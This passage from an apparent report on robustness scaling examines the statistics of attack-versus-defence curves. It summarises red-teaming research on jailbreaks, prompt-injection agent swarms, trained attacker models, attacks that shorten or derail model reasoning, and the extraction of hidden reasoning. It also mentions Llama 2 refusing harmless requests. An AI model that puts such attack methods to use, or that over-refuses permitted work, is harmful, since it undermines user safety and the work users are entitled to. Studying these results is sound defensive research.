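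### What 500 emails can show at the 2% level

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 500 emails. The measured rate is 2%, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%.

The 2% lines show attack compute, so this error carries over to the vertical axis. On a log-logit attack curve with a slope of 1, moving from 2% to either end of the interval changes the compute by a factor of about 1.9. If adversarial training has flattened the slope to 0.5, the factor is 3.4. Canale's exponent implies that a tenfold increase in model size improves the ratio of attack to defence compute by a factor of 2.5, so sampling error in a single point can be as large as that improvement. If all models face the same 500 emails, part of the error cancels out in comparisons between sizes, because an unusually vulnerable set of emails lowers every line.

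Interpolating between iterations adds little error where the attack curve is steep. Suppose the attack has succeeded on nine emails after 20 iterations and twelve after 21. Interpolation puts the 2% point (ten emails) at 20.3 iterations, and one email more or less would move it by less than one iteration. But on a flat curve, the attack may succeed on nine emails by iteration 20 and on the tenth only at iteration 60, so a single ambiguous email would change the recorded attack compute threefold.

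### Why more checkpoints are not more evidence

Each round of adversarial training starts from the previous round's weights and reuses many of the same attacked examples. If a run begins with an unusually robust classifier, its later rounds are likely to be unusually robust too. Sixty points from one run therefore provide much less information about a model size than sixty separate runs would.

A standard formula shows how much less. If n measurements have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

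n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent measurements. With ρ = 0.5, an invented but plausible value, 60 stages are worth about 2.0 independent ones and five stages about 1.7. The smallest model's line looks far better supported than the largest model's, but its height is hardly more certain. A long run does help to determine the line's slope, because it covers a wider range of defence compute.

Researchers fitting ordinary scaling laws are also tempted to add checkpoints from the middle of training. Li and colleagues refitted several datasets with and without them. Including these checkpoints sometimes made the fit more stable, but not reliably, and the effect depended on other choices in the analysis.

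### Seeds and pretraining runs

New random seeds provide more independent evidence, but three runs are a small sample. The graphs typically show the median of the runs and shade the area between the lowest and the highest. With three runs, the shaded area has only a 75% chance of containing the median of infinitely many runs. With five runs, the chance is about 94%.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed also leaves out the variation from pretraining. In the 2024 FAR.AI report, the two sources of variation together sometimes had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in model size. The small models varied less, but Howe and colleagues suspected that this was only because the attack succeeded on them nearly every time. They also expected even more variation if they changed the checkpoint and the fine-tuning seed together, or repeated the pretraining.

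If σ_p is the standard deviation from pretraining, σ_f the one from fine-tuning and k the number of seeds, the average for one model size has a standard deviation of

√(σ_p² + σ_f²/k)

For example, if σ_p is 0.25 and σ_f is 0.29, both in tenfold steps of compute, three seeds give a scatter of 0.30, and thirty seeds would reduce it only to 0.26. Reducing it much further requires more pretraining runs, which are affordable for the small sizes but not for the large ones.

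A trend with model size therefore rests on at most ten data points, one for each pretrained model. This allows a rough check on the uncertainty of the slope trends reported earlier, which Howe and colleagues used to measure whether extra attack compute helps less against larger models. With one point per size, a trend across ten sizes is significant at the usual 5% level only if R² exceeds 0.40, and a trend across five sizes only if it exceeds 0.77. Of the twelve trends for GCG and BEAST, only the GCG trends on IMDB and Helpful with Pythia are significant.

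| GCG on Pythia | Change in slope per tenfold increase in size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | −0.60 to −0.24 |
| Helpful | −0.33 | −0.46 to −0.20 |
| Harmless | −0.24 | −0.66 to +0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | −0.29 to +0.13 |

The claim that the 2% lines have slopes below 1 is better supported. If the true slopes were all exactly 1 and the errors independent, all nine fitted slopes would fall below 1 by chance in only about one in 500 studies. Systematic errors, such as those from the missing checkpoints and the strengthening attack schedule, are a greater threat to this finding because they could shift all nine slopes in the same direction.

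### An interval fifty times too narrow

The best-documented mistake about uncertainty in this field comes from a much larger study of ordinary loss. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how developers should divide training compute between model size and data. They named the model they then built Chinchilla, and the name stuck to the whole study. One of their methods fitted the loss with the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues used for images,

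L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with D now the number of training tokens. From this fit, the best model size grows as compute to the power a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original Chinchilla paper and repeated the fit. To estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, they drew 240 points at random from this set, allowing repeats, refitted the curve, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the particular sample. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, 50 times wider than the published one. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs.

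Hoffmann and colleagues' interval was too narrow because they had averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, which made the optimizer stop too early. When they bootstrapped, the parameters barely moved from their starting values, so every resample gave nearly the same answer. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms the correction, with an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reports that the narrow interval reappears if the analyst starts each refit from the finished fit to the full data, a common shortcut.

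The early stop also distorted the estimates. Besiroglu and colleagues found a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, a data exponent β of 0.37 instead of 0.28, and a coefficient B five times as large. The original fit implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter made the best use of compute. The new fit implied about 20, which agreed with the other two methods in the Chinchilla study and with how the team had trained Chinchilla. The new fit still supported the broad conclusion that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

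The paper also rounded the team's value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term of the loss about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Extrapolated robustness curves are even more sensitive to rounding because they often span more factors of ten than the measurements do.

### A range for the floor

The changes in the Chinchilla estimates also show how the parameters trade off against each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponents. Over the measured range, a curve with a higher floor and a steeper decline can look almost the same as one with a lower floor and a gentler decline.

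The invented curve from the opening section, with attack success rates of 50%, 26%, 14% and 8%, shows how wide the range can be. Its true floor is 2%. With 500 items at each point, the 95% interval for the floor runs from zero to about 7.5%. The upper limit is close to the lowest measured rate, so the data rule out almost no floor below that rate. Reporting "a floor of 2%" from such a fit would be misleading even though the number happens to be correct.

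### Fits that are almost as good as the best one

Even a perfect optimizer returns only one of many curves that fit almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) compared two curves with the same formula on an invented dataset, both with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest training scale, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of about 75.

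They then ran the standard Chinchilla procedure on four real datasets from the scaling-law literature. Other parameter choices fitted the data at least as well as the returned curve, but the compute they implied for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from imperfect optimization, since the returned fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the minimum and computes the full range of predictions from near-optimal curves. Computing the range takes minutes for a three-parameter formula, but for a five-parameter formula it exceeded their compute budget at tight tolerances.

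Such a range is not a confidence interval, because the 1% tolerance is a choice and does not measure how often the range contains the true value. Mlodozeniec and Frei also note that each of their data points comes from a single training run and that their analysis ignores the randomness in that run. Loss is much smoother than attack success, so robustness curves with a free floor or ceiling probably do worse.

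### Resampling runs and leaving out the largest models

A bootstrap for robustness curves has to resample whole training runs. Stages from the same run are not independent (60 count as about two), so resampling the 285 saved stages individually gives an interval that is much too narrow. It is safer to draw model sizes at random, then draw runs within each size, keep every stage of each chosen run, and repeat the entire calculation on each resample, from the interpolation to the final forecast.

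Some resamples will contain stages where the attack never reaches 2%. The analyst should record these as "more than the largest budget tested" instead of dropping them.

With so few runs, the bootstrap is only approximate. Resampling three runs understates the standard error of their average by about 18%. If you resample nine model sizes with replacement, any given size, including the largest, is missing from about 35% of the resamples. A large difference in forecasts between resamples with and without the largest model suggests that the forecast depends on one pretraining run.

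Refitting a curve without the largest models directly tests how much the forecast depends on them. Li and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their own models, which had between 12 million and 1 billion parameters, and then refitted it using only those with up to about 100 million. The predicted best ratio of data to model size changed greatly. Most papers in their survey reported no meaningful validation of the fitted law. For robustness curves, the analyst should also repeat the forecast with each plausible formula, because bootstrapping one formula doesn't measure how much forecasts differ between formulas.

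### A crossing point is a ratio

To find a crossing, the analyst fits a straight line to the gap between attack and defence compute, y = log(A/D), against the logarithm of model size, x. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages and b is the slope, the line reaches zero at

x₀ = x̄ − ȳ/b

The crossing point is a ratio with the uncertain slope in its denominator. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that when the denominator could be close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything. The usual approximation (the Taylor or delta method) doesn't account for this and always gives a finite, symmetric interval. The ordinary bootstrap fails in a similar way.

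Fieller's method, which dates from the 1940s, avoids dividing by the slope. It goes through possible crossing points one at a time and asks whether the fitted gap at that point is compatible with zero. A value x₀ belongs to the 95% interval if

|ȳ + b·(x₀ − x̄)| ≤ t·s·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

Here n is the number of sizes, s is the scatter of the points around the line, S is the sum of the squared distances of the sizes from their average, and t comes from the t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The right-hand side grows with distance from the data because a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the prediction further out.

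von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of the method. Plot the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical one, and draw an ellipse around the estimate to show its uncertainty. Each possible ratio is the slope of a line from the origin through the ellipse. If the ellipse stays clear of the vertical axis, these slopes form an ordinary interval. If it touches the axis, some of the lines are vertical or nearly so, and the ratio has no limit. If it covers the origin as well, every ratio is possible and the data say nothing.

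### A worked example

Suppose researchers measure the gap at seven model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis from 10^7 to 10^10 parameters. At the middle size, 10^8.5, an attack takes a thousandth of the defence compute, so the average gap is −3 tenfold steps. The gap closes by 0.4 steps for each tenfold increase in size, about the rate implied by Canale's exponent. The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 steps.

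With S = 7 and t = 2.57, the slope's 95% interval is 0.4 ± 0.29, or 0.11 to 0.69. The estimated crossing is 3/0.4 = 7.5 tenfold steps above the middle size, at 10^16 parameters. Fieller's method gives a range of about 10^13 to 10^36 parameters for the crossing.

The interval is lopsided because the gap is divided by the slope. At a slope of 0.69, the gap closes after about 4.3 steps, and at 0.11 after about 28. The symmetric approximation would put the crossing between 10^10.5 and 10^21.5, which is too low at both ends, by about 15 factors of ten at the upper one. Since nobody could build a model with 10^36 parameters, the data are compatible in practice with the curves never crossing.

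The range depends strongly on the scatter:

| Scatter (tenfold steps) | 95% interval for the crossing, in parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^14.5 to 10^18.4 |
| 0.2 | 10^13.5 to 10^23 |
| 0.3 | 10^12.8 to 10^36 |
| 0.4 | 10^12.2 to about 10^270 |
| 0.5 | above 10^11.8, with no upper limit |

The upper limit disappears once the scatter exceeds 0.41, because the slope then no longer differs significantly from zero and the data allow a gap that stays constant or widens. Formally, the interval then also includes a crossing at absurdly small sizes, where lines with a negative slope would have met. The lower limit remains informative throughout because all the measured gaps are far from zero, so such a study can show that parity is not close even when it can't show that parity will ever be reached.

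An infinite interval correctly shows what the data leave open. Franz cites proofs that if a method always gives finite limits for a ratio, its actual coverage can be arbitrarily far below its stated confidence level. Even if the true slope is 0.4 and the true scatter is 0.3, about one in five studies of this design would give an unbounded interval. If researchers published a crossing point only when its interval was finite, the published intervals could also contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

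The choice of model sizes also matters. The next table keeps the same line and a scatter of 0.3.

| Sizes measured | 95% interval for the crossing, in parameters |
|---|---|
| Five, from 10^7 to 10^9 | above 10^11.1, with no upper limit |
| Seven, from 10^7 to 10^10 | 10^12.8 to 10^36 |
| Thirteen, from 10^7 to 10^10 | 10^13.5 to 10^23 |
| Nine, from 10^7 to 10^11 | 10^13.7 to 10^22 |

Adding two larger models narrows the range slightly more than adding six between the existing sizes. But the larger models would have about 30 and 100 billion parameters, and adversarially training them would take far more compute than training all six intermediate models.

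These intervals still assume that the gap follows a straight line, that the scatter is the same at every size, and that each size gives an independent measurement.

### The range for the Spam data

Canale's interval for the compute exponent on Spam, 0.42 to 0.78, gives a range for the rough crossing point in the previous section. The gap shrinks by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.8 for each tenfold increase in model size. If the gap is 78-fold at 2.6 billion parameters, as assumed, the crossing point is between about 5 × 10^12 and 10^18 parameters. If the starting model needs one to three rounds of training instead of exactly two, the range widens to about 10^12 to 10^19.

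The fit to the four smallest models, which share a training schedule, is far less certain. Its exponent could be between −0.37 and 0.87, and with the same 78-fold gap, the crossing could be between 6 × 10^10 and about 10^24 parameters. The lower end is only about five times the size of the largest Pythia model. All of these figures also leave out the minimum of one training round per model.

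## Curves that use capability or reasoning time in place of training compute

The compute-based crossing points are uncertain by many orders of magnitude and come from small classifiers. Two other kinds of curve cover chat models, including commercial ones. One compares the attacker's and target's scores on a benchmark, and the other measures how long the target reasons before it answers.

### Attack success and the capability gap

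Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how well a model can attack a more capable one. They used four published attacks that imitate human red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Each attack had about 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the result for a pair of models was the highest success rate among the attacks. The study covered more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were all open models, which the team fine-tuned to remove their refusals so that they would take part. An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 pairs. The team described the result as a scaling law in that version and as a curve in the revised one.

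Capability here means a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from physics to law. The gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t)

with natural logarithms instead of base ten. An attacker at 0.60, for example, has a gap of about 0.8 over a target at 0.40. For each target, the team fitted a straight line across all its attackers:

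logit(attack success rate) = k·δ + b

The slope k measures how quickly success rises with the attacker's advantage, and b sets the success rate when the two scores are equal.

Average attack success across targets rose almost linearly with the attacker's score (rank correlation above 0.84), but individual targets differed greatly. The table gives some of the published fits, with b converted into a success rate.

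| Target | k | Success rate at equal scores | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 1.18 | 1.6% | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 1.00 | 2.4% | 0.09 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.97 | 5% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 1.23 | 14% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.45 | 39% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 2.05 | 94% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.18 | 57% | 0.31 |
| o3 | 1.01 | 67% | 0.29 |

Across all the fitted targets, R² averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The outliers, in the first four rows, are early Llama models that resisted attack far better than expected from their scores. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B seems to have gone through adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. On a second set of requests, every attacker succeeded more often and the curves were steeper.

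To check the approach on models outside the fit, the team combined the Qwen2.5 fits into one curve and compared it with results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. The curve matched the results closely, but all of these targets scored higher than every attacker, so the check covers only negative gaps. Fitted separately, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro have slopes of 0.9 to 1.2, about half the Qwen2.5 median of 2.1. Attack success against them may therefore fall more slowly at larger gaps than the Qwen2.5 curve predicts.

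The scores are not quite comparable either. The team tested open models without step-by-step reasoning but took closed models' scores from a public leaderboard or from their developers. If the closed models reasoned before answering, as such models normally do, part of the gap comes from the difference in testing.

### The forecast for a human attacker

Panfilov and colleagues then estimated how well a human attacker would do. They assumed a human score of 0.898, although their best attacking model reached only 0.62. They used a median line that leaves out the four outliers, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The line predicts that human red-teaming will work less and less often as targets pass the human score.

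These parameters are hard to reconcile with the fits in the paper's own appendix, which have medians of about 1.45 for k and +1.23 for b once the outliers are removed. The appendix fits use fewer attacks, but adding attacks can only raise the highest success rate, so this doesn't explain why b is lower in the forecast. One possibility is that −0.79 is the gap at which success reaches 50%. In that case b would be about 1.37, close to the appendix value. The difference has a large effect on the forecast:

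| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Human success rate, stated parameters | Human success rate, appendix medians |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.898 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 9% |

The forecast falls in both columns, but mostly over the last few points of the benchmark, where the score is least informative. If 5% of the test's official answers were wrong or ambiguous, even a perfect model would score about 0.95, and the forecast could never fall below 11% in one column and 53% in the other, however robust models became.

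The forecast also holds the attacker fixed and makes the target more capable, whereas each fitted line compares different attackers against one target. The two slopes need not be equal. For an attacker that scores 0.31, the appendix fits give a success rate of 90% against the smallest Qwen2.5 target (score 0.16) and 52% against the largest (0.63). With the forecast's slope, the rate would have fallen from 90% to about 17%. Against Llama 3.1 and 3.2 targets with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the same attacker's rates are 38%, 44%, 26% and 40%, which show no trend. The rates against small targets may be lower because these models fail to write a useful answer even when they comply. Still, for these open models, making the target more capable seems to reduce attack success much less than the formula assumes.

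The steep drop in attack success comes mainly from targets that scored above the best attacker. All of these except the largest Qwen2.5 model were closed commercial models. Their developers' safety training may explain their robustness as well as their capability does.

The Llama releases show how much safety training can matter by itself. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same capability score, 0.40 and 0.41, but the attack success rates against them at equal capability are 14% and 39%. By the formula, lowering the rate from 39% to 14% through capability alone would require raising the target's score from 0.41 to about 0.64. Human attackers could lose their effectiveness sooner than forecast if developers improve safety training along with capability, or later if developers relax it, as they apparently did between these two releases.

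### Attackers who use strong models

An attacker's capability is no longer fixed when they have access to a capable model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with prompt injection in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in teams, shared notes and searched for text that would make the target call an unrelated tool. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 queries, with the target's reasoning hidden and any separate filters turned off.

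| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |

When each Gemini model attacks itself, the capability gap is zero, but the success rate falls from 83% for the oldest model to 13% for the newest. Something other than the gap must explain the drop, presumably training against prompt injection. Kimi K3 is also a capable model, but every attacker broke it in over 90% of scenarios. With 320 queries, Gemini 4 Argon broke itself in 34% of scenarios. By contrast, human-written attacks from an earlier public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. People might have done better if they could adapt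 their attacks to the new models.

These results support the claim that human-written attacks work less well against newer models, but they also show that this trend is little evidence about attackers in general. Other work on prompt injection finds only a loose link between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public contest, found that the correlation was weak and inconsistent across models. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) even found that risk rose sharply with size among small and mid-sized Qwen targets.

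Attacking skill can also improve without a matching rise in general capability. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that trained attackers beat an untrained 8-billion-parameter model even on goals absent from their training. OpenAI trained an attacker on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much compute as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. On scenarios from the contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, limited to a single attack per scenario, roughly matched the human contestants, and GPT-Red did far better.

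OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, against which GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time on contest scenarios held out from training. General knowledge test scores would probably not reflect most of the improvement in either the attacker or the defender. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their framework might fail if someone trained a weak model into a strong attacker. Scores on hacking tasks might be a better measure. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon, which had by far the highest score on one such test, was also the best attacker at prompt injection, although the two rankings matched less consistently among the other four attackers.

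### Reasoning time as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can make them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the extra time also protects a model from attacks. They varied the reasoning effort of o1-preview and o1-mini along with the attacker's resources. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and gave the models no information about the attacks.

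| Attack | Result as the model reasoned for longer |
|---|---|
| Many examples of wrong answers placed before a maths problem | success fell towards zero, sometimes after an initial rise |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | success fell to zero in most settings |
| Known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT | robustness rose almost steadily |
| Optimized vectors inserted directly into the model's input | success usually fell, but enough vectors still worked |
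| Another model rewriting misuse requests | little evidence of improvement |

In the maths tests, it was clear which part of the prompt the model should ignore, and each problem had one correct answer. Misuse requests are more ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement there to a mismatch between the grader and the policy, because the grader could count an answer to a softened request as harmful even if the policy allowed it. That is plausible for their examples, but it also means that the clearest successes come from artificial tasks. The initial rise in some maths tests is simpler to explain, since a model with very little reasoning time may be unable to follow the attacker's instructions.

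The paper shows its results as heat maps and line graphs and doesn't fit a formula that includes a floor, so "towards zero" describes only the measured range and doesn't rule out a small floor.

Tests with people gave a weaker result. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. With 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of roughly a fifth of its value, so the middle levels can't be distinguished. The team also reused successful prompts at the other levels, and these worked 36%, 30%, 21%, 20% and 19% of the time, from least to most reasoning. Their success rate seemed to level off near 20%, although 80 prompts per level are too few to establish a floor.

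Zaremba and colleagues also found ways to attack the reasoning itself. One type of prompt makes the model think less, which greatly weakened o1-mini but had less effect on o1-preview. A monitor could flag such attacks by the unusually short reasoning. Unusually long reasoning is a harder problem to fix. Although more effort helps on average, at every requested effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause deliberately.

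### When longer reasoning stops helping

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models, forcing them to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of prompt injections to ignoring 75%, and from protecting a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time to 80%. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% at every length.

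The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted unsafe text in the reasoning as a failure. For a 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. They explain that each additional token is another chance for unsafe text to appear. If each token has at least a 0.01% chance of being unsafe, the chance that unsafe text appears somewhere is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice, the chance per token could fall below any fixed minimum. The harm also depends on the attacker's goal. A secret has leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction does little harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it.

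Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues simulated models that can call tools while they reason, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also cite a contest in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Google DeepMind's 2026 results show that attackers can use a target's visible reasoning to improve their attacks. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, showing it the target's reasoning raised its success rate from 27% to 39% against itself and from 0% to 8% against Gemini 4 Argon, but by only two percentage points against each of the two older targets. All the targets ran at a high reasoning level, which evidently did not make most of them secure.

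Extra reasoning may help so little on harmful requests because whether a model refuses is mostly settled early in its reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A simple classifier could predict fairly well whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first reasoning token, and the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These were not jailbreak tests, and the models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the results fit the flat curves for harmful requests in both earlier studies. Extra reasoning seems to help when the model can check its answer against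 a clear rule, and much less when it has to judge whether a request is acceptable.

### What the two axes predict about a crossing

On the capability axis, a crossing is the capability at which a target limits a particular attacker to a chosen success rate. To limit the assumed human attacker to 2%, the target would need an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.981 with the stated parameters, or 0.997 with the appendix medians. Ordinary errors in the test could make either score unattainable. If attackers upgrade their models as fast as defenders do, the capability gap stays constant and the formula predicts no crossing.

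The reasoning results for clear tasks suggest that enough thinking can defeat an attack with a fixed budget. They don't show which side has to increase its effort faster, because Zaremba and colleagues published no slopes for lines of equal attack success. Even a fixed attack could require an enormous amount of reasoning to defeat. If QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection kept improving along a log-logit line, reducing attack success from 25% to 1% would take about 500 million reasoning tokens per request. That estimate uses only the two ends of one curve, so it is very rough. For ambiguous requests the data suggest no crossing, and when the reasoning is exposed, more thinking helps the attacker.

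Neither prediction can be applied directly to the training-compute curves. Converting the capability gap would require knowing how much each tenfold increase in pretraining compute raises the logit of the MMLU-Pro score. With the stated parameters, reducing human success from 31% to 2% would take 3.6 tenfold increases if each raised the logit by 0.5, but 1.8 if each raised it by 1, a roughly 60-fold difference in compute. The result would still be in pretraining compute, while the 2% lines measure adversarial training. The attack axis doesn't match either, because Panfilov and colleagues gave every attacker about the same number of attempts, even though a 72-billion-parameter attacker uses 144 times as much compute per token as one with 0.5 billion.

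Reasoning tokens are easier to convert to FLOP, since each takes about two operations per parameter. For a 32-billion-parameter model, 16,000 tokens take roughly 10^15 FLOP. But the defender spends compute on reasoning for every request, including harmless ones, while adversarial training happens once per model. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the defender uses about 10^19 FLOP of reasoning per attack. A comparison with adversarial training therefore needs both the number of requests and the share that are attacks. The o1 curves cannot be converted to FLOP from public information because OpenAI has not published the models' sizes.

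## Checking the forecasts against newer and larger models

The most direct test of an extrapolated curve is to attack a model much larger than those used to fit it. Such models now exist, and some developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Known attacks mostly succeed less often on newer models, but the cards omit nearly all the information needed to place those models on a fitted curve.

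### Attack success rates in system cards

Anthropic's cards are the most useful because they give success rates for several attempt counts. They use a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which collected attacks from public contests and kept those that worked on many different models. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

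| Model | July set, 1 attempt | July set, 15 attempts | September set, 1 attempt | September set, 10 attempts | September set, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | – | 2.6% | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
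| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | – | 9.2% |

Newer Claude models generally did better than older ones on the same set of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on an older Gray Swan benchmark. An attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7, according to figures that the personal site cozypet quotes from the card.

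Comparing figures from different cards can be misleading. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. The model was the same, but the attacks and the filters around it had changed. Comparing the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Fable 5.1 would suggest that the rate had halved, while the September figures alone show a drop of almost 80%.

The lowest rates are also estimated from very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.16%.

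Older figures allow a small check on extrapolation in the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. A log-logit line through the first two figures predicts 84% after 100 attempts, which is 21 percentage points too high even though the extrapolation is only tenfold. Some scenarios may have resisted nearly every attack, which wouldn't be apparent from the first two figures. The forecasts of repeated jailbreak attempts described earlier were much more accurate, but they used the results for each request instead of two averages.

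For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks on computer use (where the model operates a graphical interface) succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11/14 and 8/14 after rounding, and the later system cards describe a computer-use test with 14 scenarios. If Anthropic used the same number here, the 95% interval for the 78.6% figure runs from about 52% to 92%.

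OpenAI and Google have published fewer results that fit such a table. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but these are refusal rates with no attempt count. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low GPT-5.6 failure rates for injections typed into the chat and higher rates for those arriving through tools. According to VentureBeat, Google's card for Gemini 3 gives only relative improvements. The more detailed Gemini results in the previous section come from a separate research paper.

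### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month by institute member Davies (2025), puts the times at 10 minutes and 7 hours. These appear to be the institute's latest published figures for expert time.

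The time needed to break a model varies greatly with the attacker's goal and the model. Davies gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also says that, among the latest models from different companies, some took the team about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

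Two models are too few to establish a trend, so the data don't support extrapolating the 42-fold increase over six months. At that rate, finding a universal jailbreak a year later would take more than 12,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Davies attributes the gain to companies' investment in protecting against certain kinds of misuse, and such investment could produce one large jump instead of a steady trend.

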